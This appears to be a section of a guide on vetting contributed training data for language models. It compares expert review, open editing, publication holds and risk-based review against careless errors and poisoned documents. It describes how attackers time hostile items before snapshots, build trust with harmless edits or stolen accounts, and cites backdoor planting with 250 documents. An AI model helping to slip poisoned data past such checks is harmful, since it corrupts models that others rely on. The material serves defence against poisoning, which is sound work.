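Removing bad material from a trained model is expensive and often incomplete, so a project needs to choose its checks before contributions arrive. The choice depends on how the project will use the material, who can review it and who might want to corrupt it.

### Questions that decide the choice

Open editing needs time to work, so it matters how soon an AI system will use the material. If volunteers fix half of the remaining faults every 30 days, 98% of the original faults are still there after a day, 85% after a week and 25% after 60 days. An agent may fetch a new manual within minutes, so someone has to check it before publication. If a pretraining snapshot is months away, volunteers have time to find and fix faults.

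A project can check items more lightly at the start if it can recall them later, as a registry that logs every download can. A dataset that strangers will copy justifies more checking before release.

The number of qualified reviewers sets a hard limit on how many documents experts can check. Five specialists who each give ten hours a week would need 200 weeks to read 20,000 documents at half an hour each. A project in that position can't run a full expert gate unless it accepts far fewer documents.

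The choice of procedure also depends on who would gain from corrupting the material. A thief could profit from a false line in the manual for a payment service, while few people would gain from a wrong date in an article on medieval pottery. Where someone has a motive, a project should expect attackers to disguise hostile items and time them to be in the collection when the snapshot is taken. Otherwise, it can concentrate on careless errors.

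Finally, refusing contributors can reduce coverage. Developers of open language models told Linåker and colleagues that multilingual datasets depend on native speakers' expertise. A project that turns away newcomers may have no other source for a language with few speakers.

Holding newcomers' work for approval may put off fewer people than critics expect. In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) compared 17 Wikipedia language editions in the year before and the year after they began holding edits from untrusted users until a trusted one approved them. Far fewer bad edits became visible, as expected almost by design. They found some evidence that people without accounts contributed less, but the effects on the volume and quality of contributions were moderate at most. Reviewing still took a lot of work. In 2017 Wikipedia's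 operators stopped adding the system to more editions, partly because of the staff time it needed.

### The invented case

The following case is invented. A project receives 20,000 documents for training a language model. Of these, 2,000 contain careless errors, 300 are hostile and 17,700 are sound. One review takes half an hour. A reviewer catches 80% of careless errors and 50% of hostile documents, and wrongly rejects 5% of sound documents.

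In **Procedure 1, the expert gate**, one expert reads each document. A fifth of the careless errors (400) and half of the hostile items (150) get through. The work takes 10,000 hours, about a year for five people working full time.

**Procedure 2: open editing.** Honest contributors publish their documents on the first day, and the project takes a snapshot 60 days later. Editors correct half of the remaining errors every 30 days, so the number falls from 2,000 to 500 by the snapshot. If the attackers publish just before the snapshot, it includes all 300 hostile items.

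**Procedure 3: open editing with a hold.** A version enters the collection only after it has been public for 60 days. The attackers' late items now have to survive for 60 days too. If editors find them as fast as honest errors, the number left is

300 × 0.5^(60/30) = 75

The 500 careless errors remain because those documents had already been public for 60 days. Corrections by trusted editors need to be exempt from the hold, or the collection would keep old errors while the corrections were held. A longer hold removes more hostile items, but at this rate it would have to last almost five months to reduce them to ten.

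**Procedure 4** sets the level of review by contributor risk. Two reviewers must approve each of the 4,000 documents from new contributors, which include 800 with careless errors and all 300 hostile items. An auditor reads a random 10% of the other 16,000 documents, which contain 1,200 careless errors.

- Careless errors from new contributors: 800 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 32
- Hostile items from new contributors: 300 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 75
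- Careless errors from established contributors: 1,200 − (120 × 0.8) = 1,104

The double reviews take 4,000 hours and the audit takes 800.

| Procedure | Careless errors left | Hostile items left | Sound documents rejected | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Expert gate | 400 | 150 | 885 | 10,000 |
| 2. Open editing | 500 | 300 | 0 | None, but much volunteer time |
| 3. Open editing with a hold | 500 | 75 | 0 | None, but much volunteer time |
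| 4. Review by contributor risk | 1,136 | 75 | 357 | 4,800 |

Procedure 4 takes less than half the work of the expert gate and leaves half as many hostile items, but it leaves almost three times as many careless errors. It suits a collection in which poisoning is the main danger. In the pretraining experiment described earlier, 100 hostile documents failed to plant a simple backdoor and 250 succeeded, so the 75 that Procedure 4 leaves might be tolerable in such a collection. It would be a poor choice for test questions or medical advice, where careless errors cause most of the harm.

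Procedure 3 does best in the table, but its result depends on people reading the documents. If a specialised collection attracts so few readers that editors need 120 days to find half of the errors, about 1,400 careless errors remain after 60 days.

The second review in Procedure 4 is worth doing only if the project fears hostile items. It takes 2,000 hours and removes another 128 careless errors and 75 hostile items. If reviewers spent those hours reviewing 4,000 more documents from established contributors, they would remove about 240 careless errors but no hostile items.

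A project can also combine procedures. If it published the documents that passed Procedure 4 and held them for 60 days, the same rate of correction would leave 284 careless errors and about 19 hostile items. The real figures would probably be higher, because faults that experts missed are likely to be harder for other readers to notice.

### How review by contributor risk can fail

Procedure 4 depends on hostile items coming from new contributors. If 100 of the 300 hostile items come from trusted accounts, two reviewers reduce the other 200 to 50. The audit covers only about ten of the 100 from trusted accounts and catches five, so 95 remain.

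It also depends on the two reviewers missing different things. The table shows what happens if what they miss overlaps partly or completely.

| Change to Procedure 4 | Careless errors left | Hostile items left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,136 | 75 |
| 100 hostile items come from trusted accounts | 1,136 | 145 |
| Half of what one reviewer misses would get past any reviewer | 1,193 | 100 |
| The second reviewer misses everything the first missed | 1,264 | 150 |
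| Trusted accounts take part and the second reviewer adds nothing | 1,264 | 195 |

An attacker can earn trust by first sending harmless work. German Wikipedia, for example, automatically trusts an account after 300 edits, at least 30 of them with comments. A patient person can meet this requirement, and a language model can do much of the writing. An attacker can also steal an established account. The defences in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* assume that maintainers and curators are honest, so they don't address this problem.

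The project can recover much of the loss by discarding everything from any account that an audit catches sending a hostile item. Suppose four trusted accounts each sent 25 of the 100 hostile items. The audit has a 5% chance of catching any one item, so it has about a 72% chance of catching at least one from a given account. With this rule, about 28 of the 100 items remain on average, compared with 95 without it. The rule does almost nothing if the attacker uses 100 accounts with one hostile item each.

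### Which assumptions have evidence

Data from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, support the assumption that some contributors need closer review. People with fewer than 2,000 reputation points generally need two approvals to edit someone else's post, while those with more can edit directly. In *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow*, Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.9 million edits that needed approval and found that reviewers had rejected 15.67%. Of 35 features, the contributor's past acceptance rate differed most between accepted and rejected edits. When a model combined the features, the 14.6% of edits it rated riskiest included 41.7% of the rejected edits. The concentration of errors assumed in the invented case, where new contributors sent 20% of the documents and 40% of the careless errors, is therefore plausible.

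The study is weaker evidence about factual errors. Of the 690 rejected edits the team examined, only about a quarter were incorrect or harmful, and more than half were of little value. The study also covers only people below the reputation threshold, so it can't show how accurate trusted contributors are.

Another way to divide the work is to rank documents by risk and review only the riskiest ones, once each. In the Stack Overflow model's ranking, the riskiest 52.3% of edits contained 80.8% of the rejected ones. If a similar ranking worked equally well on careless errors in the invented case, reviewing the riskiest 52.3% of documents would take 5,230 hours and leave about 710 careless errors. That is far fewer than Procedure 4 leaves, for slightly more work. But if the ranking were no better than chance at finding hostile items, about 220 of those would remain.

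Evidence for the 80% catch rate comes mostly from other kinds of inspection. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, reports that most inspection tasks are complex and typically have error rates of 20% to 30%. That research mainly concerns physical objects such as manufactured parts, and false sentences may be harder to spot than physical defects such as cracks.

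Journal reviewers did much worse in one experiment. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes how researchers inserted nine major errors into each of three medical papers and invited 607 reviewers to read them. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors per paper. *Keep calm and carry on* describes the same experiment and gives averages of 2.58 to 3.0 for the three papers. A reviewer who finds 29% of errors may still reject most documents that contain nine, because finding one can be enough, but would usually pass a document that contains a single error.

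If reviewers caught only 29% of the careless errors in the invented case, the expert gate would leave about 1,420 errors and Procedure 4 about 1,570. The gate's extra 5,200 hours would remove only about 150 more errors. A project should therefore measure its reviewers' catch rate before it pays them to read everything.

Catch rates also vary between reviewers. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues, 2019) compared how well nine people picked out relevant medical studies from titles and abstracts. The median share missed was 3% for experienced reviewers and 13% for less experienced ones. In the worst case, a reviewer missed 11 of 19 studies. If only one person checks each document, a weak reviewer can let many errors through before anyone notices. The team suggests that vague selection criteria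 may explain some of the misses, so a project should also test whether its reviewers understand the acceptance rules the same way.

A trial of the same kind of screening gives some support for treating two reviewers' mistakes as independent. According to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, single reviewers missed 13.4% of relevant studies and pairs missed 2.5%. If the mistakes were fully independent, pairs would miss 1.8%, which is within the trial's margin of error. Mistakes may be less independent in other tasks. In the Thiomi project, peers agreed closely but approved many sentences that experts later failed. Neither result shows what happens when an attacker studies reviewers' habits and writes something most of them would miss.

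Steady halving is a simplification, because obvious mistakes tend to be found sooner than obscure ones. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) examined 16,381 reverted edits by newcomers. About three-quarters of the reverts came within 48 hours, including 1,375 by the newcomers themselves. Suppose editors find half of the remaining obvious errors every ten days but need 120 days to find half of the obscure ones. If the 2,000 careless errors are evenly divided between the two kinds, about 720 remain after 60 days and 500 after 120 days. Under the original assumption, 500 and 125 would remain, so extending a hold may help less than it would with steady halving.

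The remaining figures are assumptions: each review takes half an hour, reviews catch 50% of hostile items, and editors find hostile items as fast as honest errors. A project can measure its own review time within a week, but the other two figures depend on the attacker's skill. If editors take twice as long to find hostile items, Procedure 3 leaves 150 of the 300 in place. If editors never recognise them, all 300 remain.

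### Criteria an auditor can apply

An auditor needs the project to set separate limits for careless and hostile material before the review begins. Suppose the project in the invented example tolerates careless errors in at most 5% of accepted documents and allows at most 100 hostile items. The auditor could then apply six criteria.

1. **An independent sample meets the limit for careless errors.** People who took no part in the review read 1,000 random accepted documents. If they also catch 80% of careless errors, they should find no more than 29, which gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%. They would expect to find about 18 after the expert gate and 49 after Procedure 4, so Procedure 4 would almost certainly fail.

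2. **Reviewers catch enough planted hostile items.** The auditor submits disguised test items through ordinary accounts and keeps a list so that the project can remove them afterwards. Suppose reviewers catch 25 of 50. The uncertainty in that result means that two independent reviewers could leave anywhere from about 40 to 125 of the 300 real items, so the project hasn't shown that it meets the limit of 100. If they catch 100 of 200, the upper figure falls to about 98.

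3. **Pairs of reviewers don't miss the same items too often.** If each reviewer catches half of 200 planted items and their mistakes are independent, both should miss about 50. If both miss 80, they share a blind spot, and the project needs a second reviewer with different training or from another institution.

4. **Trusted accounts remain subject to checks.** The project can show when and why it trusted each account, and its audits include recent work from established contributors. One confirmed hostile item leads to a review of everything from that account.

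5. **Every version served its full hold.** Software can check this for the whole collection by comparing publication dates with the snapshot date. The only exceptions should be corrections by named, trusted editors.

6. **The project knows what it refused and can recall what it accepted.** Under the expert gate, about a third of the 2,635 rejected documents would be sound. The auditor should have someone reread a sample of rejections and compare the results by language and subject. The auditor should also pick an accepted document at random and ask for its contributor's other submissions, all known copies and every training run that used it. If the project can't produce that list within a working day, it isn't ready to rely on after-the-fact correction.
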